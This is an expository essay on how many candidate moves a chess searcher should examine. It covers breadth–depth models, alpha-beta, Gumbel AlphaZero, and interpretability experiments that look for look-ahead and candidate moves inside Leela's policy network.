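Suppose a program can evaluate 1,000 final positions. If it searches two plies ahead, it can consider about 32 moves in each position, which is roughly all the legal ones. At three plies it can consider 10, at five plies only 4, and at ten plies 2. In general, a program that can evaluate B final positions can consider B^(1/D) moves per position at a depth of D plies. With a million final positions, it could consider 16 moves per position at five plies, only four times as many as with 1,000.

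This arithmetic limits the size of the whole tree, but a search can be wider at some positions than at others. Campitelli's international master calculated 77 branches that all came from a single base move. The size of the tree therefore doesn't determine how many candidates a search considers at the root (the position on the board).

### Breadth against depth

In *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (2020), Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues studied this choice in its simplest form, without a tree. A decision maker faces many options, each with an unknown chance of success. They have C samples, each a single trial of one option, and must decide in advance how to distribute them. After seeing the results, they choose the option that looks best.

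If they try M options L times each, then M × L = C. Suppose that every chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The average chance of success of the chosen option is then

U = 1 − [1^M + 2^M + … + (L + 1)^M] / [(L + 1)^M × (L + 2)].

The table gives the result for a small and a large budget.

| Samples | Options tried | Trials of each | Average chance of success of the choice |
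|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.67 |

With four samples, it is best to try four options once each. With 100 samples, trying 100 options once each is almost as bad as trying only two, because dozens of options succeed in their single trial and can't be told apart. Above around five samples, the best number of options is roughly the square root of the number of samples, so with 100 times as many samples, it is best to try only ten times as many options.

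The best number of options to try also depends on how common good ones are. When most options are good, Moreno-Bote and colleagues find that the decision maker should try slightly fewer and test them more thoroughly. When good options are rare, the best number is higher and grows as about C^0.64, and trying each option only once is best up to about ten samples.

A chess player learns something from each line before starting the next, which this model does not allow. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also study a version in which the decision maker samples in waves, each limited to the options that have done best so far. The best plan starts with many options and quickly narrows them down. It tries more options in total than the one-step plan, but the square-root rule still comes within 9 per cent of its result.

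They also apply the rule to chess. If a player can imagine about 100 moves before choosing, the rule gives 10 immediate moves, and they cite estimates of 6 to 12. The think-aloud counts are lower than the rule gives. Gobet's masters calculated 58 positions on average, which corresponds to between seven and eight base moves, but they examined 3.2. Campitelli's grandmaster calculated 487 positions in the middlegame, which corresponds to 22, but examined four. One possible reason is that the model assumes all options look equally good at the start. Moreno-Bote and colleagues point out that someone who already knows which options are promising should sample fewer.

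When people have no such knowledge, they seem to try more options than the rule recommends. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, participants had a budget for testing apricots from many suppliers before choosing one. As the theory predicts, they tried as many suppliers as they could when the budget was small and ignored most suppliers when it was large. But the number they tried grew as roughly C^0.75, faster than the square root. So the small number of moves that masters examine probably reflects their knowledge of chess more than a general human tendency to consider too few options.

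### Planning in a deep tree

*Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2022) extends the theory to sequences of choices, using a tree with unlimited branches and depth. Sampling a node shows whether it carries a reward of +1, which happens with probability p, or a loss of p/(1 − p), so an unsampled node has an expected value of zero. The planner distributes C samples over the tree before seeing any results, then takes the path with the highest total.

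In the main comparison, the planner samples b branches at every node it reaches and goes as deep as its budget allows. The best number of branches is almost always two. Sampling more than two helps mostly when good nodes are rare (p below 0.1) or when the planner has fewer than ten samples.

For example, with ten samples and p = 1/2, a search with two branches per node fills two levels of the tree and half of the third. By Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote's method, the best path then has an average value of 1.80. With three branches per node, the search reaches only part of the second level, and the average is 1.62. Sampling ten different first moves and nothing deeper gives 1.00. Depth helps because a longer path can collect more rewards. But a single branch has an average value of zero at any depth, because the planner has no alternative if the results are bad.

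Sampling too many branches is also a worse mistake than sampling too few. A planner that always samples two branches loses at most about 40 per cent of the best possible value, and its losses are significant only when samples and good nodes are both scarce. A planner that always samples 20 branches loses about 40 per cent or more over a large range of conditions.

Two branches per node still produce many lines. With 1,000 samples, the planner reaches the ninth level, where there are 512 paths. The recommendation is therefore to consider two first moves and a large tree after each.

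The planner in this model makes every choice and collects rewards along the way, but in chess the opponent chooses every second move, and the value of a line depends on the position it leads to. Two candidates are probably too few for the opponent's replies, because a player who considers only two may miss the one that beats them.

The model also leaves out feedback. In the preprint of the same paper, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021) first guess that feedback would favour depth even more, because the planner could drop bad branches early, but later guess that it would cause a shift towards breadth. The experiment with waves supports the second guess, though it had no tree. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe are more definite that initial preferences can only reduce the number of moves worth considering.

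*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues) derived good strategies for a planner that can react to what it finds. Best-first search, which always extends the line that currently looks best, was close to optimal in only some circumstances, and people changed their strategy accordingly. Probably no single number of branches is right for every position.

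### Why early selective programs lost

Shannon estimated that a type A program, which calculates every possibility, would need about a billion evaluations to look three full moves ahead. At one evaluation per microsecond, that would take more than 16 minutes for each move. He recommended a selective type B program instead, partly because de Groot's protocols showed how selective masters are. His type B program scores each move by how forcing it is, so checks and captures score higher than quiet moves. The required score rises as the program looks deeper, so it considers fewer moves at each level. At the root, however, it considers every legal move.

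Later programmers did limit the number of moves considered at the root. Mac Hack, a program from the 1960s, considered only the N best-looking moves in each position, with N usually smaller at greater depth. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was the most popular approach until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger.

Selective programs lost because their first guesses were poor. Marsland quotes the programmers David Slate and Larry Atkin, who saw the main danger in leaving out a key move near the root, because later search cannot recover it. Small risks also add up. If a program's filter keeps the right move 95 per cent of the time, and a line needs three such moves, the program will miss the line about one time in seven. Slate and Atkin eventually "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching",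 as the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes them. Blitz's developers did the same once they had a faster computer.

In 1980, the full-width program Belle and the selective program Chaos tied for first place in the computer world championship, and Belle won the playoff convincingly. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. But Belle ran on hardware built for chess, so the match did not test the two search methods alone.

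### How alpha-beta rejects moves cheaply

A method called alpha-beta made it practical for full-width programs to include every move. Suppose a program has found that a bishop move wins a pawn against any defence. It then looks at a rook move and finds a reply that wins the rook. The rook move is already worse than the bishop move, so the program can skip the other replies. Alpha and beta are the two limits the program uses to decide when it can skip replies.

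The saving is greatest if the program always looks at the best move first. With W moves in each position and a depth of D plies, it then has to evaluate only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. With 35 moves and two plies, that is 69 positions instead of 1,225. The program looks at all 35 replies to the best move and one reply to each of the other 34. De Groot described the same task when he worked out what it would take to prove that a move is best. At four plies, the program evaluates 2,449 positions instead of about 1.5 million.

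Alpha-beta has to examine every root move, because it can reject a move only after finding a good reply to it, but it divides its effort very unequally. In the ideal four-ply search, 1,259 of the 2,449 positions come after the best move, and only 35 come after each of the other 34 root moves. The program works out the exact value of one move and shows only that the others are no better. Modern engines still mostly work this way, with some selectivity added.

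Such a program has either one candidate or 35, depending on the definition. It works out some consequences of every base move, so it has 35 by the definition used for human players. But a person who rejected 34 moves this quickly would probably mention few of them aloud.

The saving also depends on examining strong moves first. A program that looked at the worst moves first would save little or nothing, so programmers have their engines try captures early, along with moves that have refuted other lines. A poor initial ranking of moves slows an alpha-beta program, but it can make a selective program miss the best move.

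### Search guided by learned probabilities

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It brought selective search back with much better first guesses, which come from a policy network. Leela began as an attempt to reproduce it. For each new visit, the program picks the move a with the highest score. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give the formula for a simplified case:

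score(a) = q(a) + c × π(a) × √(1 + N) / (1 + N(a))

q(a) is the value the search has found so far for move a, between 0 and 1, or zero if it has not visited the move. π(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high network probability and few visits.

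Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.8, the search finds a value of 0.5 for it, and c is 1. If every visit so far has gone to this move, a move with a probability of 0.1 gets its first visit after about 40 visits, and one with a probability of 0.01 after about 2,700. If the search instead finds a value of 0.2 for the leading move, those numbers fall to about 15 and 550. The search therefore widens when the leading move turns out worse, as human players' search does.

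The formula sets no fixed number of candidates. The search tries every legal move if it has enough visits, but with a realistic number, most visits go to the few moves to which the network initially assigned high probabilities, unless its probabilities are fairly even.

### Choosing the number of root candidates

Danihelka and colleagues show that this kind of search can fail when the budget is small. During training, the network learns from the search, so the search has to find better moves than the network would choose alone. Searching only the moves the network rates most likely doesn't guarantee this. For example, if three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1, picking a move at random with these probabilities scores 0.2 on average. A search that visits only the two most likely moves never finds the good one and scores 0.

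Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, has an explicit number of root candidates, m. It chooses a move in three steps:

1. It adds a random number to the network's score for each move and keeps the m moves with the highest totals. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to drawing m different moves one by one according to their probabilities.
2. It visits these moves equally often, adds a term to each total that increases with the value found, and drops the lower half.
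3. It repeats the second step with the remaining moves until the budget runs out, and plays the move with the highest total.

In the example with three moves, a draw of two includes the good move 49 per cent of the time, so the search can score up to 0.49 on average, compared with the network's 0.2. Before the search, the move with the highest total is one drawn at random from the network's probabilities. Adding a term that increases with value can change the choice only to a move of higher value. If the search judges values correctly, its choices are therefore at least as good on average as the network's own.

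The repeated elimination is called sequential halving. The program divides its visits equally among the rounds, so the surviving moves get more and more attention. With 24 visits and eight candidates, it works like this:

| Round | Moves still under consideration | New visits to each | Total visits to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The search examines eight moves in total, but an average of 4.7 are still candidates at any one time. Danihelka and colleagues illustrate the method with a search of 200 visits that starts with 16 candidates and cuts them to eight, then four, then two, for an average of 7.5.

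The main tests used Go on a nine-by-nine board and compared a Gumbel version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns the rules for itself, with the ordinary version. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer visits per move. The Gumbel version learned reliably with only two, one for each of two candidate moves. In chess, with 400 visits per move, Gumbel AlphaZero performed about as well as ordinary AlphaZero, so the new method mainly helps when visits are scarce.

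With 200 visits per move, the Go program learned more slowly with four candidates than with larger numbers, and Danihelka and colleagues used up to 16 in their other Go experiments. But these results come from training, when a program has to try moves that its network underrates, or the network will never learn that they are good. A program whose network has finished training may need fewer candidates, because it only has to play well.

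Sampling a few moves also works when listing them all is impossible. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of MuZero that plans over a small sample of the possible actions, so it can handle problems such as continuous control, where there are infinitely many.

### Budget and first guesses

For budgets between a few dozen and a few hundred positions, these methods suggest examining roughly two to 16 base moves. Two is the minimum for any comparison and the best number in Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote's tree. The square-root rule, which requires no knowledge of which moves are good, gives five for 25 samples and 14 for 200. Sequential halving starts with up to 16 and ends with two. Alpha-beta is an exception because it includes every legal move, but it spends about half its effort on one of them if it orders the moves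 well.

The number of candidates an efficient search examines grows slowly with its budget, and much of the extra effort should go into depth. The quality of the first guesses can matter more than the budget. If a searcher's first guess is the best move half the time, its second a quarter of the time, and so on, halving each time, then four candidates include the best move in 94 per cent of positions, and eight in more than 99 per cent. A searcher with no idea which of 32 legal moves is best would need 30 candidates to reach 94 per cent.

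Human limits may therefore not be the reason masters examine only three or four moves. A faster searcher with equally good first guesses might also gain more from searching those moves more deeply than from examining a fifth or sixth. The right number still varies with the position, because first guesses are better in some positions than in others. That may be why the grandmaster in Campitelli's study examined 13 moves in one position and only four in each of two others.

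## Turning the human count into a prediction for a network

In position A, strong players examined three or four moves on average and seldom considered more than three at a time. Predicting what a competent network would do in the same position requires deciding what counts as examining a move inside a network, and whether a layer corresponds to a moment of human thought or to a whole session.

### What corresponds to a human candidate

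The simplest approach is to count the moves to which the network gives a high probability, but this may include moves that de Groot would have left out. He did not count moves that players mentioned while getting to know the position but never investigated, and a high probability may mean no more than such a mention. The count can also miss candidates, because a network that calculated a bishop move and rejected it would give the move a low probability despite having examined it. Sandmann and colleagues even describe puzzles in which the network seems to work out the winning line and then ranks another move higher.

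Researchers can also look for moves in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each square. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a future move from these numbers. A probe might succeed by learning some chess itself, so Jenner and colleagues also trained one on a copy of the network with random parameters. That probe found the square of the player's move after next 15 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the probe on the real network. The comparison shows that the information comes from the trained network, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports that probes could also find the opponent's future moves, although altering the activations on those squares had little direct effect on the network's choice.

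The closest match to de Groot's count is the number of base moves whose consequences the network works out and uses. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar standard to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using those plans to influence actions. In chess, that influence can also lower a move's probability, because players often calculate a move and then reject it.

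This standard is stricter than the one used for the human counts. The Swiss expert S21 examined eight moves in position A but considered a reply to only four of them. A network that worked out the consequences of four moves would therefore match S21, even though S21's count is eight.

### Serial and parallel designs

Human players consider candidate moves one at a time, but each of the 15 layers in Leela's network updates all 64 squares at once. The number of candidates to expect at one layer therefore depends on whether the network processes them one at a time or together.

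In a serial design, one group of layers evaluates the first candidate move, the next group evaluates the second, and so on. If each candidate takes s layers and L layers are available, the network can examine L/s moves. Leela needs some layers to encode the position and some to select a move, so suppose 12 of its 15 layers are available. If a line of three plies takes four layers, one for each ply and one to carry the result back to the base move, the network can examine three moves.

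Such a network works on one move at a time but has to store its earlier results. It holds one move during the first four layers, two during the next four and three during the last four, for an average of two. If it stored only the best earlier move alongside the current one, the average would be 1.7. Both figures are close to the averages of 1.5 to 2.1 open moves in the protocols of S21, Cortlever and the class player C2.

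In a parallel design, the network picks several moves early on and analyzes them all at once, so it can examine more moves without using more layers. If it examines four, it holds all four at every layer until it starts to drop some. The number of moves counted at a middle layer should therefore resemble the total a player examines in a session, rather than the smaller number the player is considering at any one moment.

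A serial network should therefore have about two candidates at a middle layer, and a parallel network should have more. Comparing the candidates at several layers can help tell the designs apart, because different moves should matter at different layers in a serial network, while several moves should matter at the same layers in a parallel one. The comparison also gives the total number of moves examined. If moves a and b matter at layer 5, and b and c at layer 9, the network has examined three moves, though only two at each layer.

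Transformers seem better suited to the parallel design. Each layer has its own parameters, so a serial network would have to learn the same calculation again for each group of layers. Within a layer, the same parameters apply to every square, so the network can learn a calculation once and use it for moves anywhere on the board.

Research on simpler search problems also suggests that transformers could search in parallel. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), the task is to find a path through a graph, a set of points joined by links. The paper's hypothesis is that the network searches from every point at once. For each point, it stores the set of points reachable within a certain number of steps, and each layer can in theory double the size of this set by merging it with another point's set. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) presents a construction that doubles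 the distance instead. If one layer represents every path of up to r steps, the next can find paths of up to 2r by joining two of them, so three doublings extend paths from one step to eight.

Chess is unlikely to allow such large savings. A link in a graph stays open whatever happens elsewhere, but a chess move can block another move or make it possible, and the opponent chooses every second move.

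The last step of Leela's network also favours a parallel design, because it scores each move from the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, so most moves have their own place on the board. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, connect this arrangement with signs of parallel processing in a newer Leela network. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela stores information about moves mainly on the squares where they land, so moves that land on the same square are harder to keep separate. In position A, for example, White can capture on d5 with a knight or a bishop, and someone who counted important squares would count these two candidates as one.

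A network that reuses its layers could work more like a person, one step at a time. The Sokoban network passes its activations through the same three layers three times before each action, for nine layers of calculation in total, and carries its plan over to the next action. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps, its plans improved during that time. But it appeared to extend several parts of its plan at once, which suggests that a network can learn to work in parallel even when it could work sequentially.

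### The effective number of candidates

Many studies of policy networks start from the output, so it helps to have a single figure for how many moves share the probability. Counting every move above zero just gives the number of legal moves, and a cut-off such as 5 per cent is arbitrary. The effective number of candidates is the number of equally likely moves that would be as spread out as the actual probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. It has two common forms, the exponential of the entropy and 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities:

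- N₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)
- N₂ = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Suppose three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030, so N₁ = e^1.030, or about 2.8. The squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so N₂ = 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Three equally likely moves would give exactly 3 for both measures, and a single certain move would give 1.

N₁ and N₂ differ more when many unlikely moves each have a small probability. If one move has a probability of 0.7 and 30 others have 0.01 each, N₁ is 5.1 and N₂ is 2.0. Chess networks usually give some probability to many poor moves, so N₂ is safer for comparing networks with people.

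The same formulas work for human players if shares of thinking time replace the probabilities. S21 spent 612 seconds on eight moves, more than two thirds of that time on the pawn move to b4 and the queen move to d2. His effective number of candidates is 5.0 by the first formula and 3.9 by the second. An effective number of four in a network is therefore not comparable to S21's plain count of eight.

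A network that has not searched can still have a high effective number in its output because it is uncertain. Lin and colleagues give an example in which White can checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, a pawn capture 35.8 per cent and another queen move 26.1 per cent, so N₂ is about 3.5. They traced this split largely to White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. When they removed the network's internal signal for that pawn, the probability of checkmate rose to 90.6 per cent and N₂ fell to about 1.2. The high effective number resulted from misjudging White's defences, although the network may have computed something about all three moves.

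The effective number can also be low after a search. Keres examined three moves in position A and then played one. If a network examined three moves and ended up giving one of them a probability of 95 per cent, its effective number would be about 1.1.

Leela's training makes the output even harder to interpret. If the network perfectly predicted how the external search divided its visits, its output would have the same effective number as those visits, even if the network used only pattern recognition. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the training games add random noise to the probabilities at the root so that the search also tries moves it would otherwise neglect. The spread in the output therefore depends partly on how the developers set up the external search.

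Rescaling the network's scores changes N₂, even though the network's calculation stays the same. Leela's search program can divide the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. With a temperature of one half, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and N₂ falls from 2.6 to 2.0.

An effective number is more informative about search if it measures how much each move's consequences affect the choice. Lin and colleagues use the entropy formula in a similar way to measure how widely the important effects are spread over the board's squares. Suppose that disrupting what the network has computed about three moves changes their scores by 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Their shares of the total effect are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and N₂ is 2.6. But if 30 other moves each show a meaningless effect of 0.05, N₂ rises to 5.8. The experimenter therefore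 has to measure this background noise and subtract it before calculating N₂.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would give people and the network the same positions. So far, researchers have mostly chosen positions to suit the network. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because the player had sacrificed a piece there. Such puzzles are good for finding look-ahead, but they provide little evidence of how many moves the network examines in an ordinary position.

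*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* describes a search of about four million puzzles for positions with two promising lines. Leela had to give each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and each later move in the two lines at least 70 per cent. Only 609 puzzles met these and several other conditions. Because the set includes only positions where two moves dominate, it can show that a network examines two moves, but not that it usually stops at two.

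The test should therefore include several kinds of position, such as de Groot's positions A, B and C, with enough examples of each kind to average out the peculiarities of individual positions. The players and the network should also be about equally strong. Leela's ratings come from Lichess, so it would be better to match the network to the players by the quality of the moves they choose in the test positions than by rating. De Groot's players did not see how the game had reached the position, so the fairer comparison is with the version of Leela's network that receives only the current position.

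Experimenters then need to separate moves that the network examines from moves that merely look plausible, and activation patching is well suited to this. The experimenter slightly changes the board, runs the network on the changed position, and copies some of the resulting activations into a run on the original position. If the output changes, those activations contained information that the output depends on.

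Jenner and colleagues generated many random changes to each position and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. This helps to rule out features that any chess network would notice, such as a piece that the opponent can simply capture. To count candidates, one could apply the method to each base move separately:

1. Record strong players as they think aloud about each position, and list the moves they examine.
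2. Add control moves that the weaker network rates just as highly but that few players examine.
3. For each move, find a small change to the board that matters mainly after that move. In position A, for example, an extra Black defender of d7 would spoil one of Keres's lines after the bishop capture on d5.
4. Copy the activations for that change into the original run, one layer at a time, and measure the effect on the move's score.
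5. Count the move as a candidate at that layer if the effect is clearly larger than random changes of the same size produce.
6. Remove each candidate in turn and see which move the network chooses instead.

The control moves show whether the method picks out particular moves or responds to anything plausible. They should not automatically set the zero point, since the network might examine moves that people ignore. Another control is to hide only a move's consequences. Jenner and colleagues did something similar by blocking information flowing out of a future move's destination, while still letting the network connect that square with the one the piece came from. The network could then consider the move itself but not easily what the piece would do next. If doing the same to a base move leaves its score unchanged, the network probably favours the move for reasons other than its consequences.

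Bush and colleagues removed a candidate in this way from the Sokoban network. They built levels with a short route and a long route, then altered the network's activations to mark the short route as one it would never take and to point towards the long one. When they altered the last of the three layers, the network took the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials where it was choosing its own path, and in 80.6 per cent where it was choosing a path for a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials respectively. But the network could have computed the long route only after the short one was removed, so the experiment does not show that it represented both routes beforehand.

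The experimenter should look at the moves' scores as well as their probabilities, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose two moves each have a probability of 45 per cent. Lowering the score of one by 1 raises the probability of the other to 63 per cent, even though the other's score hasn't changed. To show that a move's consequences mattered, the experimenter therefore has to find an effect on that move's own score.

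A weak intervention can also miss a candidate because the network stores the same information in several places. In the checkmate example, Lin and colleagues blocked three signals indicating that a bishop supported the queen's attack. This lowered the probability of checkmate only from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent, whereas reversing the signals lowered it to 0.7 per cent. But strong interventions can do unrelated damage, so they need controls of equal size. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) included such a control in its Sokoban study. Clearing the memory of 59 groups of activations that stored the plan lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while clearing 37 other groups lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. Clearing just 37 of the 59, to match the control, still lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

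### Expected results by type of position

The table turns the human counts into predictions. The last three columns are a new derivation, not measurements or published forecasts.

| Type of position | Moves people examined | Serial network: total | Serial network: held at one layer | Parallel network: total, and held at a middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best move that is hard to find (position A) | 3–4 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 3–4 |
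| A plan matters more than calculation (position B, first part) | About 3 | About 3 | 1–3 | About 3 |
| Several reasonable moves (position C) | 3–7 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 3–7 |
| Long calculation (Campitelli's middlegame) | 1–4 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–4 |

The human figures for position A are the averages for Gobet's masters and de Groot's grandmasters. The figure for position B is an average over six players of different levels. The figures for position C come from de Groot's two grandmasters and two masters, and those for the long calculation come from Campitelli's two titled players. Campitelli's players examined more moves in position C, up to 13, but they took as long as half an hour, so their results are a poor comparison for a single forward pass.

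The serial totals assume 12 available layers and three or four layers per candidate. A longer line might take six layers, which leaves room for only two candidates. The parallel network has no such limit, so its total follows the human one. At a middle layer, it holds all its candidates if it has not yet dropped any.

Position C is the most useful for telling the designs apart. A parallel network should examine more moves there than in position A and hold more of them at one layer, while a serial network would soon run out of layers. Measuring only the total number of moves examined in position A would do little to distinguish the designs, since the expected total is three or four for both.

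The predictions are less certain than their narrow ranges suggest. Players of similar strength differed by several moves in how many candidates they considered in the same position, and the human counts include some moves that players dismissed without calculating. A network with either two or six candidates in position A would not be surprising.

### Objections to a human standard

A network does not share the limits of human working memory. People can probably keep about four chunks in mind, while Leela's network has 768 numbers for each of 64 squares, or 49,152 at every layer, and could have room for dozens of candidates. This is a good reason not to treat the number of moves people keep open at once as a maximum for networks. The difference matters less for the total number of moves people consider, because players can store their verdicts in long-term memory and return to them later.

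Training also gives the network a different task from a player's. A player only has to find one good move, and gains nothing by knowing whether the fourth-best is slightly better than the fifth. Leela's network has to predict the share of visits for every legal move, so getting the fourth and fifth right also improves its training score. It might therefore examine moves that no strong player would. Or it might estimate those moves' shares by rules of thumb and calculate only for the top moves, where errors usually hurt its training score more.

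The human count predicts how many moves a network examines if it searches, but the network may not need to search at all. Sandmann and colleagues cite a study by Nikankin and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb instead of following a general method. Chess players can also do well without much calculation, as Campitelli's grandmaster did on the ten-second problems. A strong network that considers no candidate moves could play as well as one that considers four.

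More basically, the base move may be the wrong unit. The Sokoban network builds its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it prunes paths that run into obstacles, and that stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. A chess network might likewise start from a possible checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it. For most of the forward pass, it would then represent several goals but no list of base moves. Working backwards is probably less useful in chess because, unlike in Sokoban, an opponent can interfere, but an experimenter who looks only for base moves could miss this kind of search.

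The main argument for the human standard is that some reasons for examining few moves apply to any searcher. A searcher with limited computation and good first guesses usually does better by looking further ahead than by considering more candidates. A fixed number of layers limits the computation Leela's network can do, and its play suggests that its first guesses are very good. Parallel processing makes it easier to consider extra candidates, but they still have to share the same activations and the same attention heads, the units that pass information between squares.

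Considering many candidate moves also has limited benefit because few legal moves in chess are good. A searcher that already suspects which moves are good has little reason to examine 20. De Groot's evidence for this comes from a single game, but the limit would apply to a network as much as to a person.

The total number of candidate moves a person considers is a reasonable first estimate for a network that searches selectively. The number they keep in mind at once is a weaker guide, because it depends on human memory and on the habit of calculating one line at a time. It should apply only if the network also calculates one line at a time.

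### Which results would count against search

Suppose that in many positions like C, where several moves are reasonable, changing the consequences of the network's top move affects that move's score, but changing the consequences of any other move has no effect. If this held for stronger interventions and at different layers, the network would be looking ahead along one line without comparing it with others. If even the top move's score did not depend on its consequences, there would be no evidence of look-ahead, and pattern recognition would be the better explanation.

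Finding a single candidate in one position would prove much less, because a network could still search by comparing many continuations of the same base move, as Campitelli's international master did. Counting base moves does not detect this kind of search.

A network could also search many more candidates than people do. If it computed something about all 56 moves in position A, it would not be selective the way people are, but it might quickly refute most of them, as an alpha-beta program does. The experimenter would have to check whether the network considers replies to each move or only judges the resulting position. If it never considers a reply, it is comparing positions one ply ahead, which is a very shallow search at best.

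Several other results would be weak evidence either way. The output might be concentrated on one move or spread over five, with or without search. The network might also play the wrong move after a sound search because something later in the forward pass overrode the result. The opponent's replies might show no clear effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this could be because the reply is usually obvious in their puzzles, or because removing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse.

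Even clear evidence of several candidate moves inside a network could have an explanation other than planning. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* acknowledges that its methods cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned typical sequences of moves as single patterns, and recognise two of them in the same position without calculating either.

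This explanation would be easier to test with unfamiliar positions. Bush and colleagues tried the Sokoban network on levels with extra boxes and targets, and on levels where walls appeared and disappeared. In some cases it still formed suitable plans. A chess experiment could use random positions, as Holding and Reynolds did with people, or slightly altered rules. If the network still worked out the consequences of several moves and chose well among them, it would be hard to argue that it had simply memorised the lines.

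## What chess networks show when their candidates are counted

Studies of Leela's policy network give good evidence that it looks ahead along one line, and some evidence that it looks ahead from two candidate moves in the same position. They do not count its candidates the way de Groot counted a human player's. The network's move probabilities after each layer are available for several puzzles, and we can use them to calculate an effective number of candidates, but this number measures how widely the network's preferences are spread, not how many moves it looks ahead from.

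### Look-ahead along one line

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found the first evidence of look-ahead in Leela's network. They used puzzles with a single winning move, and kept only those in which Leela assigned a probability of at least 50 per cent to that move and to each of the next two plies.

Patching in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time, showed which squares mattered. One was the square where the player's second move lands, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activations there at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a drop of this size takes a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from this square, the altered square and the square of the first move, replacing the activations at the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by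 an average of only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up square back to the square where the first move lands. Removing that single connection, out of the head's 4,096 connections between squares, lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking information about what the piece could do after the follow-up move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer solutions.

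The probe predicted the follow-up square with 92 per cent accuracy. It started from the square of the first move, so it read the continuation of only that move, which was already known to be the winning one. The network might also have stored the continuation of a rival move, but the probe did not test for this.

The patching results have the same limitation. Jenner and colleagues measured how much each replacement lowered the odds of the winning move. A replacement that disrupted a rival move would tend to raise those odds, so this measure would not pick out squares that matter only to a rival. By the standard of the fair test, the experiments show that the network works out at least one base move in these puzzles. They don't set an upper limit, and positions with one clear solution are poorly suited to finding one.

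### Two lines in the same position

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz tested whether the chess network Leela looks ahead along a second line of play. The experiment used 609 puzzles in which Leela gives most of the probability to two first moves, which start lines A and B. Both lines are three plies long, and the two first moves and two follow-up moves land on four different squares. Cruz left out puzzles that end in checkmate because the network seems to handle them differently, and altered each board to weaken both lines.

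Lichess puzzles have a single winning move, and one of the two lines is always the solution, so Leela was split between the right move and a worse one. Players in position C face a different problem because several moves there are reasonable.

Replacing the activations on the square where B's first move lands consistently made A more likely, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, since the network calculates a move's score partly from that square. Replacing the activations on the square where B's follow-up lands also often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. This second result is more informative because it shows that the network's choice between two immediate moves depended on squares that matter only two plies later.

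Cruz graphs these effects but does not state their averages, so they cannot be compared exactly with the 1.88 for a single line. The effects cover a smaller range than in the single-line puzzles, which Cruz attributes largely to the odds being split between two lines. The graphs cover 267 of the 609 puzzles, in four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71.

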